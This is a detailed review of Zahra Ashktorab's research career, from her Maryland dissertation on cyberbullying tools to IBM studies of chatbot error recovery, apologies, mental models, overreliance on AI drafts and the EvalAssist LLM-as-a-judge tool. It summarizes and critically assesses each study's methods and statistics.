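# Zahra Ashktorab: from doctoral research at Maryland to human-AI interaction at IBM Research

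## Doctoral research on cyberbullying at Maryland and the move to IBM

Zahra Ashktorab is a researcher at IBM Research who studies how people use, understand and evaluate artificial intelligence (AI). Her field is human-computer interaction (HCI), the study of how people use computer systems and how best to design them. She works mostly on human-AI interaction, the part of HCI concerned with systems that use AI to predict, generate or act. Lately those systems have often been large language models (LLMs), which are trained on large amounts of text and produce text in response to a prompt. Her entry in the bibliographic database CSAuthors, *Zahra Ashktorab*, lists at least 54 papers from 2013 to 2025, the latest on topics such as chatbots that apologize.

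Computing researchers publish much of their work at conferences rather than in journals, and three conferences recur in her career. CHI, the Conference on Human Factors in Computing Systems, covers all of HCI. CSCW, on Computer-Supported Cooperative Work and Social Computing, covers technology that people use together, including social media. IUI, on Intelligent User Interfaces, covers the intersection of HCI and AI.

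Ashktorab received her doctorate in 2017 from the College of Information Studies at the University of Maryland, College Park. Her advisers were Jennifer Golbeck and Jessica Vitak. In her acknowledgments, she credited Golbeck with the computational expertise and Vitak with the theoretical ideas. A conference biography published by O'Reilly (2019), when she was at IBM, describes the degree as a PhD on human-computer interaction. In her dissertation, *Designing Cyberbullying Prevention and Mitigation Tools*, Ashktorab (2017) argued that cyberbullying "cannot be solved through strictly algorithmic approaches".

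Most earlier computing research on cyberbullying had trained classifiers, programs that sort text into categories, to pick out abusive posts. Ashktorab objected that bullying differs from one platform to the next and depends on who is writing to whom. Friends swear at each other fondly, and cropping one girl out of a group photograph can be bullying without a single abusive word. She proposed combining data analysis with teenagers' own ideas and putting more effort into helping people recover after an attack. She then carried out four studies, the first three with colleagues.

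### Why people stayed on ASKfm

ASKfm was a social network where anyone could send a user a question, anonymously by default. The question stayed private until the user answered it, when both the question and the answer became public. News reports had tied the site to several teenage suicides. Ashktorab, working with Golbeck, Vitak and Eben Haber, wanted to know what else went on there and why young people kept using it.

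In October 2013 she searched for posts urging someone to die, which led to 19 public profiles. Starting from these, she followed the people who had "liked" posts until she had collected more than 8 million exchanges from over 40,000 users. She then applied latent Dirichlet allocation, a statistical method that finds groups of words that tend to appear in the same texts, to a random sample of 300,000 exchanges and a second sample of about 80,000 that contained swearwords. The method requires the number of topics to be set in advance. She did not know the right number, so she tried 10, then 20, and so on up to 100, which gave 550 topics in all. She kept the most coherent fifth, had graduate students judge those, and merged the 53 that remained into 11 kinds of exchange.

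Bullying was one of the 11. The others included compliments, defense of bullied users, requests for pictures, talk of self-harm, and trading "likes". Bullying was the most anonymous kind, and defense and compliments were the least. But a post's anonymity did not show whether it was harmful, since the next most anonymous kinds after bullying were harmless ones such as picture requests. Because the search began from abusive posts, the sample cannot show how common each kind was on the site as a whole, a bias Ashktorab acknowledged.

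In a January 2015 survey, 243 ASKfm users aged 18 to 20 were asked why people answer cruel questions, which makes the questions public. They were recruited through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks, and about half had been victims of cyberbullying. More than half (54.8%) chose the wish to have others comment in their defense. About a fifth had sent anonymous questions to themselves, nearly half of them to respond to harassment on their own page. This is some of the better evidence for the thesis, because a filter that silently deleted every cruel question would also have deleted the chance for friends to defend the victim.

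### Kind messages from a stranger

Ashktorab and Vitak first ran an experiment to test whether support from strangers, like support from friends, might help. The participants were apparently the same 243 people, since the two chapters give identical figures for age, sex and experience of bullying. Each respondent saw a mock ASKfm page with an insult and a reply to it, which was kind in three conditions and neutral in the fourth. They rated how the reply would make them feel on a scale from 1 (much worse) to 100 (much better), imagining in turn that it came from a good friend, an online-only friend and an anonymous user. Kind replies from an anonymous user averaged 69.6, compared with 59.7 for the neutral one. Who sent the reply made no significant difference, but who sent the insult did, with insults from a good friend hurting most and those from a stranger least.

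Ashktorab then built a working system that looked for bullied users on ASKfm and sent them supportive messages, which she called Cyberbully-Reversal Pings. Some called out the bully by name. Others gave advice, including crisis line numbers, and the rest were friendly compliments in the site's slang.

She sent 59 messages in the first round and got 18 replies. Several people were baffled to receive advice about suicide or bullying, which suggested that the classifier was flagging the wrong users. For the second round she retrained it on bullying alone and kept only the friendly messages: 46 sent, 9 replies, all of them warm. In the third she wrote only to people whose profiles showed recent activity, and the reply rate jumped to 30 out of 45. She concluded that such messages should be friendly, timely and gender-neutral. (She also wrote that the advice messages drew no replies at all, although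 the same chapter quotes a puzzled answer to one.)

A reply rate is a limited measure because it indicates whether a message seemed to fit the moment, and someone can send a polite thank-you without feeling any better. The study also had no comparison group of bullied users who received no message. Ashktorab could not ask the recipients how they felt because they did not know that researchers were behind the messages, and she feared that telling them would cause distress. She defended the deception as integral to the test, but in the same pages she wrote that researchers should not take advantage of public content and should look for ways to obtain consent.

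Researchers in her field disagreed about this, and Ashktorab helped study their views. Vitak, Shilton and Ashktorab's 2016 CSCW paper, *Beyond the Belmont Principles*, examined the ethical beliefs and practices of people who do research with online data. The Belmont principles are American ground rules from the 1970s for research on human subjects. Katie Shilton, who also sat on Ashktorab's dissertation committee, later presented the work in *Changing Practices in Big Data Research Ethics* (2019) as a survey of 263 researchers, meant to document where they were converging and where they still disagreed. The open questions she listed included whether people know that researchers use their data and whether informed consent is feasible. In *Emerging Ethics Norms in Social Media Research*, an essay that draws partly on the 2016 paper, Shilton (2021) reported that differences in ethical beliefs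 or practices did not correlate with discipline, such as computer science or social science, or with type of employer, such as a university or company.

### Designing with teenagers

Ashktorab's third study used participatory design, a method in which the future users of a tool help to design it. Ashktorab and Vitak (2016) published the work at CHI as *Designing Cyberbullying Mitigation and Prevention Solutions through Participatory Design With Teenagers*. In spring 2015 the researchers met two classes at a private high school, fourteen ninth graders and seven twelfth graders, for five sessions each. The students first discussed social media, then worked through invented bullying scenarios, and finally built, combined and criticized prototypes. In the scenario session they kept proposing tools that already existed, so in the next session the researchers handed out markers, stickers and pipe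 cleaners and told them to build something.

They came up with nine designs. SMILE would hold back any comment containing a word from the user's own list until the user accepted or rejected it; one girl pointed out that she would accept a swearword from her best friend. Exclusion Prevention would use face detection to detect when a user was cropping someone out of a photograph, then prompt the user to reconsider. The Positivity Generator would replace abuse with uplifting quotations from a favorite celebrity; the sessions used Kanye West. The Broiler would have insulted bullies back, but the students decided that this was unethical.

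They also discussed what counts as bullying, and disagreed only about repeated cropping. Some said it was merely rude, because it was not aimed directly at the victim and did not reach a wide audience. One girl answered that making someone feel insecure is bullying too. A classifier needs examples with agreed labels, but these 21 people could not agree on how to label this scenario, even though they were close in age and attended the same school.

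The study added to earlier design work by emphasizing the aftermath of cyberbullying. Bowler and colleagues had proposed seven themes for tools against it, and Ashktorab and Vitak read most of them as aimed at changing the bully. Three of the students' nine designs aimed instead to comfort the victim, and the researchers proposed "designing for support" as a separate theme. The evidence is narrow, though. Only five of the 21 students had been cyberbullied, and the group generally did not see it as a problem at their school. The designs were sketches and craft models, not working software. Ashktorab noted that Instagram and Twitter adopted custom word filters after the paper came out, but she gave no evidence that the paper influenced them.

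### Reminders of better times

The last study adapted the idea behind the Positivity Generator, replacing the celebrity with the user's own friends. Ashktorab wrote a Facebook application that gathered a participant's photographs and posts, picked out friends who appeared with them in more than two tagged photos, and used sentiment analysis (software that rates text as positive or negative) to keep only the positive material. Participants then got three emails a week with collages and friendly comments from their past. She called this Curated Technology Mediated Memory.

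She invited 3,000 first-year students, and 200 completed the opening survey. Of these, 98 used Facebook regularly, had had some bad experiences online and were willing to continue. Only 29 went on to finish all four weekly check-ins and the closing survey.

Participants' average score on a short scale of general well-being rose from 14.07 to 15.27, a statistically significant increase (p = 0.04). Scores for loneliness and happiness did not change significantly. In the closing survey, 52% liked the reminders, 14% disliked them and the rest had neutral or mixed feelings. Sentiment analysis could identify cheerful comments but could not detect that a friendship had ended, and participants found photographs of friends they had drifted away from useless or bittersweet. Some also found it creepy that a stranger was emailing them about their own past.

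The well-being result is weak support for the tool. The study used three scales, and the usual correction for multiple tests would lower the significance threshold to about 0.017, so one result at p = 0.04 would not be significant. Ashktorab also used the Mann-Whitney U test, which is designed for two separate groups, not for the same people measured twice. The 29 who stayed may have been the ones who liked the emails. There was no control group, which mattered more than usual because the study ran during the 2016 presidential election. More than a third of the bad experiences students reported in their weekly check-ins concerned the election, so their mood might have recovered on its own as the quarrels died down. Few were being bullied in any ordinary sense during those weeks, so the study hardly tested relief from bullying.

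Ashktorab conceded much of this. She called the work preliminary, said that the small sample limited its results, and advised later researchers to include a control group. She also maintained that a control group would have strengthened the statistics without adding to the design lessons, which were her main contribution. This is a reasonable defense of findings such as people's dislike of being reminded of lost friends, which do not require a control group. However, the study does not establish whether the reminders work.

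The claim that algorithms alone are not enough is better supported, though less well than it first appears. In the ASKfm study, about a fifth of the posts that her classifier flagged as bullying were not, and it missed about a quarter of those that were, but a better classifier might make fewer errors. The cropped photographs are stronger evidence because people disagree about what the cropping means. Even so, the students' own remedy was face detection, which is an algorithm, followed by a prompt that left the decision to a person, so the dispute is mostly about the word "strictly". None of the four studies compared a purely automatic system with one that kept people involved, so the dissertation supports its claim with examples rather than a direct test.

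### Harassment of women, and the move to IBM

Alongside the dissertation, Ashktorab worked with Vitak and two Maryland journalism scholars, Kalyani Chadha and Linda Steiner, on the harassment of young women. In a CSCW paper, *Identifying Women’s Experiences With and Strategies for Mitigating Negative Effects*, Vitak, Chadha and colleagues (2017) drew on a survey of 659 undergraduate and graduate students. They measured the severity of harassment as well as its frequency, since one threat may matter more than many rude remarks. For *Women’s Responses to Online Harassment*, Chadha, Steiner and colleagues (2020) interviewed 23 women who had been harassed. Some had come to treat harassment as normal, while others censored themselves or withdrew, which limited their part in online discussion. The burden of coping therefore fell largely on the women. The 2020 paper lists Ashktorab's affiliation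 as IBM Research.

Ashktorab's connection with IBM went back to her student days. *Zahra Ashktorab*, a profile on the website of the Grace Hopper Celebration, a conference for women in computing, dates from her second year as a doctoral student. It lists internships at IBM and Data Science for Social Good, as well as at the Smithsonian Institution and the National Institutes of Health. Her interests then were detecting cyberbullying, making predictions from social media data, and evaluating user experience.

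Ashktorab received her doctorate in 2017, and O'Reilly's program for an October 2019 conference lists her at IBM Research, so her permanent appointment there began sometime in between. An undated University of Maryland biography describes her as a research staff member at IBM's Thomas J. Watson center, where she studied "social technologies, AI systems and their influence on user behavior and interaction". At the 2019 conference, she and her IBM colleague Casey Dugan ran a session in which the audience had to guess the backdoor, or hidden trigger, that made a hacked classifier go wrong.

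## How people understand AI systems and when they rely on them too much

At IBM, Ashktorab turned from the harm people do to each other online to the trouble they have with AI systems. Some of her papers are about how a system and its user recover from a failed exchange. Others are about mental models, which are people's ideas of how a system works and what it can do. Others are about how far people rely on a system's output in their own work, and especially about overreliance, which is accepting the output when it is wrong.

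A person can like how an AI system behaves and still misunderstand it or rely on it too much. Suppose an employee asks a company chatbot about parental leave. She may like the way it apologizes for a mistake, wrongly believe that it will remember her correction next week, and then copy its next wrong answer into an email. Asking her whether she liked the apology would reveal neither the false belief nor the copied error, so the IBM studies used different measures. People chose between ways for a chatbot to recover from a mistake, answered questions about a system whose real behavior the researchers had already worked out, or wrote text that the researchers then checked for the system's errors. In research elsewhere, reported in *Warmth and Competence in Human-Agent Cooperation*, people played a two-player game with AI agents. Their impressions of an agent were a better predictor of whether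 they would play with it again than its results were.

### Recovering from a misunderstanding

Many chatbots of the late 2010s used a classifier that compared the user's message with a fixed list of requests and gave each request a confidence score. If every score fell below a threshold, the chatbot had probably misunderstood. *Resilient Chatbots* (Ashktorab, Jain and colleagues, 2019) compared eight ways the chatbot could then respond. Justin Weisz and Q. Vera Liao, both then at IBM, were among the co-authors.

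In the paper's banking example, a customer wants to add a daughter to a credit card, and the chatbot takes this as a request to add a new card. The chatbot could act on that guess, ask the customer to confirm it, say it did not understand and repeat its opening question, offer a menu of likely requests ending in "none of the above", or pass the customer to a human agent. The remaining three strategies explain the failure so that the customer can rephrase: the chatbot highlights the words that led to its guess, names those words in a confirming question, or points out the words it did not recognize.

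The researchers ran the study on Mechanical Turk, where 137 of 340 participants failed the attention checks, leaving 203. Each of these participants read pairs of scripted conversations, chose the chatbot they preferred and said why, for a total of 1,624 choices. The two conversations in a pair had the same setting (shopping, banking or travel) and the same ending, which was a failure in half of the scripts. The researchers ranked the strategies with the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each strategy a positive score *s* such that the probability of participants preferring A to B is *s*(A) / (*s*(A) + *s*(B)).

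People preferred the menu to each of the other seven strategies, and pointing out unrecognized words came second. Handing over to a human ranked last when the conversation ended well but second when it failed, so people wanted a human only when the chatbot couldn't help. Those who enjoyed small talk with chatbots were more tolerant of one that acted on its best guess, perhaps because menus and highlighted words felt mechanical.

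The menu succeeded even though people talking to each other generally prefer to correct their own misunderstood remarks rather than have the listener do it. Ashktorab and colleagues suggested that this was because people don't mind being at fault in front of a machine, and because clicking takes less effort than retyping.

The case for explanations is weaker than the case for menus. The researchers concluded that people generally favored both, but pointing out unrecognized words was the only explanation strategy that significantly beat any of the simpler strategies by the paper's own threshold; the two keyword strategies did not. That threshold was lenient because the researchers divided the usual 0.05 by eight, the number of strategies, rather than by 28, the number of pairs to compare. Dividing by 28 would make the menu's lead over the unrecognized-words strategy borderline (p = 0.002)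 but leave the menu's other leads significant.

The main limitation is that participants read scripts instead of solving a problem with a working chatbot. The menu helps only if it lists the right request, and it appears precisely when the classifier is unsure. The researchers acknowledged this problem and noted that people liked the menu even in the failed conversations. One participant said it "ends the conversation quicker when it doesn't understand".

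### Which apology people prefer

LLM chatbots fail more often by giving a fluent but wrong answer than by not recognizing a request, and when the user objects, they apologize. Ashktorab, Buccella and colleagues (2025) studied these apologies in *Who's Sorry Now*. The team had three IBM researchers and six people from the University at Albany, mostly philosophers.

The researchers started from the philosopher Nick Smith's account of a full apology, which has twelve typical features, including accepting responsibility, committing to reform and feeling sorrow. A recorded message that apologizes for keeping callers on hold has hardly any of these, and the researchers called such scripted apologies rote. An explanatory apology describes how the mistake happened, and an empathic apology focuses on the harm to the other person. Some people dispute that a chatbot can apologize at all, since it arguably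 has no beliefs or intentions. The researchers set this dispute aside and treated a chatbot's words as an apology if the same words would count as one when a person said them sincerely.

In a preregistered experiment, for which the team filed its data collection and analysis plan in advance, 162 people recruited through Prolific read stories about a chatbot and a user called Alice. In one, the chatbot gave her a reservation time in the wrong time zone. In another, it cited an article that did not exist. In the third, it suggested nursing or teaching after she said she liked problem-solving and teamwork. Participants saw two apologies at a time, each followed by the same correction, and chose one.

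| Chatbot's mistake | Order of preference | Statistically significant differences |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong reservation time | Explanatory, empathic, rote | All three pairs |
| Invented article | Explanatory, empathic, rote | None |
| Gender-biased career advice | Empathic, explanatory, rote | Empathic over each of the others |

Across all the stories, participants preferred explanatory apologies most and rote ones least, and every difference was significant. About half of the people who chose an explanatory apology said they appreciated the explanation. Those who chose the rote one mostly liked that it was short. In the bias story, the explanation blamed stereotypes in the training data, and some participants took this as an excuse. Participants also disagreed about whether Alice had reason to complain. One called her "overly sensitive", while another saw "blatant sexism".

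The experiment used only one story for each kind of mistake, so the differences may come from the wording. The explanation "I didn't account for the time zone difference" gave Alice the exact cause of the error. The explanation for the invented article was a general remark about how chatbots generate text, and the one for the career advice repeated the stereotype. Participants might have preferred a better explanation in all three stories. The experiment also didn't test a chatbot that corrected itself without apologizing, so it cannot show that any apology is better than none.

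The study also does not show that apologies restore trust, because participants rated their willingness to trust the chatbot's next answer for each kind of mistake, not for each apology. They said they would be more willing to trust it after the wrong reservation time than after either of the other mistakes. A company that wanted customers to come back would need to test separately whether apologies help.

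The kind of apology people preferred depended somewhat on their personality. People who enjoyed chatting casually with chatbots tended to prefer empathic apologies, and people who wanted to understand and control chatbots tended to prefer explanatory ones. More surprisingly, empathic apologies also appealed to people who thought chatbots less capable of feeling, planning or telling right from wrong. Ashktorab and colleagues suggested that warmth might make up for what those people thought the machine lacked. This last result (p = 0.024) may also be due to chance. The researchers tested eight traits against three types of apology, and with about two dozen tests one would expect roughly one result below p = 0.05 even if no trait mattered.

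When asked to explain their views, about two-thirds of participants wrote that chatbots lack human qualities such as emotions or consciousness. Yet in the bias story they preferred the apology that sounded most like it came from a person with feelings. People's beliefs about a system are evidently separate from what they like in it. An earlier group of IBM studies had examined such beliefs directly.

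### Mental models in a word game

The studies used a cooperative game called Passcode. One player gives one-word hints about a secret word, and the other tries to guess it. The game suits research on mental models because each player has to work out how the other thinks. IBM had trained AI agents for both roles, first on data about people's word associations and then by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards. The agents could also use a database of common-sense facts.

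Gero, Ashktorab and colleagues (2020), in *Mental Models of AI Agents in a Cooperative Game Setting*, studied WordBot, the agent that gives the hints. Katy Gero was at Columbia University, and her IBM co-authors included Casey Dugan, Qian Pan, James Johnson and Werner Geyer, who often write with Ashktorab. To judge whether players understood WordBot, the researchers first had to understand it themselves, and they could not easily predict its hints from its design. Its database contained many facts about Paris, including the Eiffel Tower and the Louvre, but its hints for the word "paris" were "city", "usa" and "plant".

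They therefore analyzed WordBot's actual games. It had no memory of earlier rounds and rarely changed its hints in response to a wrong guess. About 35% of its hints about places were bad, compared with 11% of those about food. It sometimes gave antonyms, which players did not expect.

Eleven people recruited from IBM then played while thinking aloud, some alone and some in pairs. Their most common remarks, 18 out of 100, were about moves that surprised or upset them. One player was confused to get both "chill" and "hectic" as hints for the same word. Some players immediately blamed WordBot, while others made excuses for clearly useless hints or felt stupid for not understanding them. Players often revised their idea of how WordBot worked when they saw the answer.

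In the larger study, 89 Mechanical Turk workers guessed words from WordBot's hints, with up to five guesses per word, and then answered questions about how it worked. The researchers split them at the median number of wins. The losers believed more strongly than the winners that WordBot adjusted its hints to their guesses (an average rating of 4.6 against 3.9) and that it remembered earlier rounds (4.4 against 3.6). They also thought it gave antonyms more often. The two groups did not differ significantly in what they thought WordBot knew about food, places or pop culture. People who played ten rounds understood WordBot no better than people who played five.

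The study found no benefit from practice, which matters for design because companies often hope users will learn a system's limits by using it. But the practice was only five extra rounds of a word game, and the study did not follow people over weeks. The link between winning and understanding is harder to interpret because the researchers could not control who won. A good mental model may have helped people win, or losing may have shaped their beliefs. Losers saw longer runs of hints, which could have looked like adjustment. Across seven questions, the three significant results had p-values of 0.01 or 0.02, and a strict correction for multiple comparisons would put all three in doubt.

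Ashktorab and her IBM colleagues next used the game to study how players felt about their partner. *Human-AI Collaboration in a Cooperative Game Setting*, a 2020 CSCW paper, describes a study with 164 Mechanical Turk participants. The researchers varied whether players believed their partner was a human or an AI, and how confident the partner appeared. Players who thought their partner was human found it more likeable, intelligent and creative, and felt more rapport with it, but their game results were no better or worse. The main limitation is the setting, a short game between strangers with nothing at stake.

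*Effects of Communication Directionality and AI Agent Differences in Human-AI Interaction* (CHI 2021) studied 199 players and found that the size of the bias against AI partners depended on which agent people played with and on the direction of communication, such as whether the partner was leading or responding.

More recent work suggests that the bias persists with newer technology. Kleinert and colleagues (2026), in *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions*, had 492 people exchange personal questions and answers with a partner whose replies came from either a person or an LLM. When participants thought their partner was human, the LLM's replies created more closeness than the human replies in the more emotional conversations. Labeling the partner as AI reduced the closeness but did not eliminate it.

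### Copying a wrong answer

A player who misjudges WordBot loses a round, but when people rely on AI for real work, its mistakes can end up in the product. Ashktorab and colleagues studied this problem in data labeling, where people tag the examples that AI systems learn from. Their 2021 CSCW paper, *AI-Assisted Human Labeling: Batching for Efficiency without Overreliance*, looks at batch labeling, in which a person applies one label to a group of items assembled by an AI system. This lets the person label many items with one click, but if the system has grouped them badly and the person does not look closely, many will be mislabeled.

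With LLMs, the work changed from choosing labels to editing text. A company that wants a chatbot to answer questions about its personnel policies needs example conversations to train it on. Having an LLM draft the answers and a person correct them is cheaper than having two people write a dialogue. But the drafts may contain hallucinations, which are plausible-sounding statements with no basis in the policy document, and any that the person doesn't correct end up in the chatbot's training data.

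In *Emerging Reliance Behaviors in Human-AI Content Grounded Data Generation* (2024), Ashktorab, Desmond and colleagues tested whether cognitive forcing functions could prevent overreliance on AI in writing tasks. These features interrupt routine thinking and make people consider a question before they accept an answer. Buçinca and colleagues had earlier found that they reduced overreliance when people made decisions with AI advice, although people disliked the most effective ones. The IBM team again included Pan, Johnson and Geyer, along with Dugan, who had since moved to the RAND Corporation.

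The participants were 34 employees of the company, about a quarter of them from human resources. Each answered eight questions from imaginary colleagues on subjects such as maternity leave and hotel bookings, with the policy document and an AI draft on the screen. The drafts came from Flan-T5-XXL, an open model that Google released in 2022, and a version of it trained further for this kind of dialogue. Four of the eight drafts were hallucinations. Each participant was also assigned one forcing function, which was switched on for half of the tasks:

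- Formulate: the participant wrote an answer before seeing the draft.
- Read First: the participant saw the policy document before the rest of the task.
- Highlight: the screen marked passages in the document that resembled the draft.

Four of the researchers scored the answers without knowing which condition each came from. They used six yes-or-no questions about faithfulness to the document, accuracy and completeness, and also judged whether each answer used any of the AI's text.

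The forcing functions did not measurably protect people from hallucinations. Answers averaged 5.77 out of 6 when the draft was sound and 4.34 when it was a hallucination, and none of the three functions significantly narrowed that gap or changed how often people used a bad draft. Ashktorab and colleagues wrote in their introduction that the functions improved quality overall, but that difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.079).

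This is weak evidence that forcing functions are useless, because there was little overreliance for them to prevent. People used some of the AI's text in 92% of the tasks with sound drafts but in only 13% of those with hallucinations, about 18 of 136 answers. The instructions had warned them that the AI might be wrong and told them to check the document, which was beside the draft. People in a hurry at work may be less careful. The Highlight function may also have worked badly, since one participant complained that it nearly always marked the wrong passage.

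The fall in quality is hard to attribute to the hallucinations alone. The same four questions always came with bad drafts and the other four always with good ones, and the questions with bad drafts may have been harder. The correct answer to the maternity-leave question, for example, was that the agent did not know and the employee should ask a manager. Giving each question a good draft for some participants and a bad one for others would have separated the two effects.

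When asked whether an employee could pay for a personal hotel stay with the corporate credit card, the AI wrongly said yes in its draft. One participant kept that sentence and added the correct rule from the policy document, which was to use a personal card, so the final answer contradicted itself. Studies of decisions usually record only whether a person accepted or rejected the advice, but this participant did both. Another participant was in the Formulate group, where people wrote their own answer before seeing the AI's draft, which was supposed to encourage independent thought. This participant first wrote that they did not have the information, but dropped that answer after seeing the draft and submitted a reworded version of it.

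Ashktorab and colleagues also suspected that Formulate might backfire. When it was switched off, people in the Formulate group used the AI's text in 61% of their answers, compared with 42% in the Highlight group, perhaps to save effort after having to write their own. This difference was not significant (p = 0.09). The researchers recommended using such features only when the AI is not confident, but the result is weak evidence for a design rule, especially because hallucinating models can sound confident and be wrong.

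The paper's sorting of participants into types is less reliable. It classifies 19 of the 34 as underreliers, people who passed up sound drafts, including some who also overrelied. But participants left only about 11 sound drafts unused in total, too few for 19 people to have each passed one up. The finding that underreliers wrote better answers than overreliers therefore needs checking. The count of 12 people who used at least one hallucination does fit the other figures, so about a third of the participants used some wrong text despite being warned beforehand.

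Measuring reliance was laborious. The software recorded when participants pressed the copy button, but they had not pressed it for 45 of the 142 answers that used the AI's text, so counting button presses alone would have missed nearly a third of the cases. The researchers had to read all 272 answers and discuss the doubtful ones. They suggested that LLMs might eventually do this kind of rating, with people checking the results. Ashktorab also pursued this approach with the evaluation tool EvalAssist.

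## Using language models to judge other models' output

Before a language model can rate text, a person has to decide what makes the text good. Ashktorab had already studied how machine learning practitioners make a similar decision about whole models. In *Fairness Evaluation in Text Classification*, Ashktorab, Hoover and colleagues (2023) asked 24 practitioners to choose a classifier that would flag toxic comments on a new social media site.

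Toxicity classifiers often learn to treat words like "gay" as signs of abuse, because the words appear often in abusive training examples. Group fairness requires a classifier to be about as accurate on comments that mention a minority as on comments in general. Individual fairness requires it to treat similar comments alike, so it should classify a message congratulating two "gay" men the same way if "gay" is replaced with "young".

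The researchers trained a standard model, another designed for individual fairness and a third designed for group fairness. Participants chose a model after seeing overall accuracy, again after seeing accuracy on comments about particular groups, and again after seeing four sentences in which the identity word changed. They then ran ten checks of their own and made a final choice.

| | Standard model | Individually fair model | Group-fair model |
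|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy (average of accuracy on toxic and on harmless comments) | 89.6% | 88.3% | 88.3% |
| Comments whose verdict survived a change of identity word | 50% | 74% | 72% |
| Average accuracy gap for minority groups, in points | 6.0 | 4.5 | 4.6 |
| Chosen after overall accuracy | 88% | 4% | 8% |
| Chosen after group figures | 42% | 8% | 50% |
| Chosen after example sentences | 29% | 67% | 4% |
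| Final choice | 38% | 46% | 17% |

The two fair models scored almost the same on these measures, and the individually fair model was slightly ahead even on group fairness. Yet participants preferred the group-fair model by 12 to 2 after seeing the group figures, and the individually fair model by 16 to 1 after seeing the sentences. A few examples apparently swayed them, though everyone saw the views in the same order, so the earlier views may also have influenced later choices. Participants also disagreed about which errors matter. Some would rather flag too much, while others would rather miss some abuse than remove harmless posts.

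### Rating and comparing

In the fairness study, the researchers supplied the metrics, whereas with LLM-as-a-judge, people write their own standard and a language model applies it. *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) defines the practice broadly, as using LLMs to evaluate "objects, actions, or decisions" by predefined rules, criteria or preferences. In Ashktorab's work, one LLM rates or compares the outputs of another using a written criterion, such as "The summary accurately conveys the main points of the article."

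In direct assessment, the judge rates each output separately against the criterion. In pairwise comparison, it picks the better of two outputs, and the software ranks all the outputs by how often each wins. Direct assessment needs far fewer judgments, but pairwise comparison can reveal finer differences.

Suppose a team has ten summaries of an article. Direct assessment takes 10 ratings, while comparing every pair takes 10 × 9 / 2 = 45 comparisons. LLM judges sometimes favor an answer because of where it appears, which is called position bias. The team can detect it by repeating each comparison in reverse order, for a total of 90. With 100 summaries, the same procedure would take 9,900 comparisons.

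*EvaluLLM* (Desmond, Ashktorab and colleagues, 2024), a three-page paper at IUI, presented an IBM tool for LLM-assisted evaluation. The same year, Qian Pan, Ashktorab and colleagues published *Human-Centered Design Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge*. Practitioners wanted to test a criterion on a small part of their data before paying for a full run, and to be warned by the tool about bias. The IBM team built both features into its next tool, EvalAssist. Hyo Jin Do's web page about the project, *LLM-as-a-Judge*, lists Ashktorab as one of three user researchers, who worked with machine learning researchers, an engineer and a designer.

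### How EvalAssist works

Ashktorab, Daly and colleagues described the tool in *EvalAssist* (2025), a CHI workshop paper. A user first chooses direct assessment or pairwise comparison and adds any background the judge needs, such as an article being summarized. For direct assessment, the user writes the criterion as a question with a set of permitted answers, such as a yes-or-no question about whether the summary contains the article's main topic. A pairwise criterion needs only a description. The user then selects a judge model and pastes in a few outputs, optionally marking the answer they expect for each.

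The judge model first writes a free-form assessment of the output. In the version that Desmond, Ashktorab and colleagues (2025) presented in *EvalAssist* at the AI conference AAAI, the software then selects the permitted answer to which the model assigns the highest probability. This restricts the judge to the listed answers, though it can still pick the wrong one. The model also summarizes its assessment for the user.

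To check for position bias, the software repeats the judgment with the options in a different order and displays a red warning if the result changes. It does this for direct assessment too, so the ten summaries would take 20 ratings. The check does not detect a mistake that the judge makes both times.

The results appear next to the user's expected answers. Where they differ, the user can read the explanation, rewrite the criterion or switch to another judge, and run the test again. Once satisfied, the user downloads a ready-made code notebook that applies the criterion to the whole dataset through Unitxt, IBM's open-source evaluation library.

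According to both EvalAssist papers, the tool had more than 700 users inside IBM, which is evidence of demand but not of accuracy. IBM has since released it for free as part of an evaluation initiative of the AI Alliance, a group that promotes open AI development.

### What practitioners did with it

Ashktorab was first author of the main user study, *Aligning Human and LLM Judgments* (Ashktorab, Desmond and colleagues, 2024). The team posted it as a preprint in October 2024 and presented a revised version in 2025 at UIST, a conference on user interface software and technology. Both versions describe the same 15 participants and 131 evaluation runs, so they are one study. The two EvalAssist papers draw on it for their statements about which method users prefer.

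The participants were IBM employees who had evaluated models before, including data scientists, software engineers and research interns. They wrote criteria for three tasks: picking good summaries of a news article, judging the inclusiveness of an email about an office Christmas party, and checking whether a chatbot's answers about personnel policy were faithful to the policy document. Everyone did each task once with each method, and stopped when they were satisfied with the criterion.

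Seven participants preferred direct assessment, four preferred pairwise comparison, and four said it depended on the task. Those who preferred direct assessment found it clearer and felt more in control. One pointed out that a ranking puts one output first even when all the outputs are bad. Those who preferred pairwise comparison liked writing one sentence instead of a scale, especially for something as hard to define as a good summary. One participant whose preference depended on the task would use direct assessment to check compliance and pairwise comparison to find the single best answer.

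The paper's screenshots illustrate the objection to rankings with four summaries of an article about the auction of a dress that Vivien Leigh wore in *Gone with the Wind*. Under direct assessment, the judge rejected all four, citing a lack of accuracy and clarity in one of them. In pairwise comparison, that summary beat the other three, and the judge cited its accuracy and clarity in explaining one of the wins.

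People ran significantly more evaluations with direct assessment (p = 0.003), which Ashktorab and colleagues interpreted as a sign of greater engagement. But people ran few evaluations with either method. The reported difference of 0.72 runs per task and the total of 131 runs imply averages of about 1.8 runs per task for direct assessment and 1.1 for pairwise comparison. Most people therefore seem to have run their pairwise criterion once and not revised it. They may have been satisfied with the first result, or they may not have seen what to fix, because the pairwise explanations were hidden behind a pop-up window. The pop-up may also be why participants rated the explanations as more helpful in direct assessment.

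The researchers wrote in their conclusion that people and judges agreed more under direct assessment. Their results section does not report this finding, only a marginal difference in agreement between tasks (p = 0.08).

The most common change to a direct-assessment criterion was to make it more specific (37% of changes), followed by switching to another judge model (18%). Some people made their criteria too specific. One required a good summary to describe Vivien Leigh's dress "with details of price and date", which would be useless for any other article. Others wrote criteria so vague that the meaning of "inclusive" was left to the judge model.

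Participants disagreed about what "inclusivity" meant. Some wanted the email to mention every culture's holidays, and others wanted it to mention none. One person took inclusivity to be about money and checked that the gift exchange stayed within a $40 budget. The teenagers in Ashktorab's dissertation had disagreed similarly about whether cropping someone out of a photograph was bullying. The researchers recommended that everyone affected by an evaluation agree on what such words mean before a language model is used as the judge.

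### Synthetic test cases

Testing overly narrow criteria on more varied examples can help fix them, but companies often have few examples they can use. Santillán Cooper, Ashktorab and colleagues (2025) added a feature to EvalAssist that uses an LLM to write test examples. They described it in *Synthetic Data for Evaluation*, a paper at the language technology conference EMNLP.

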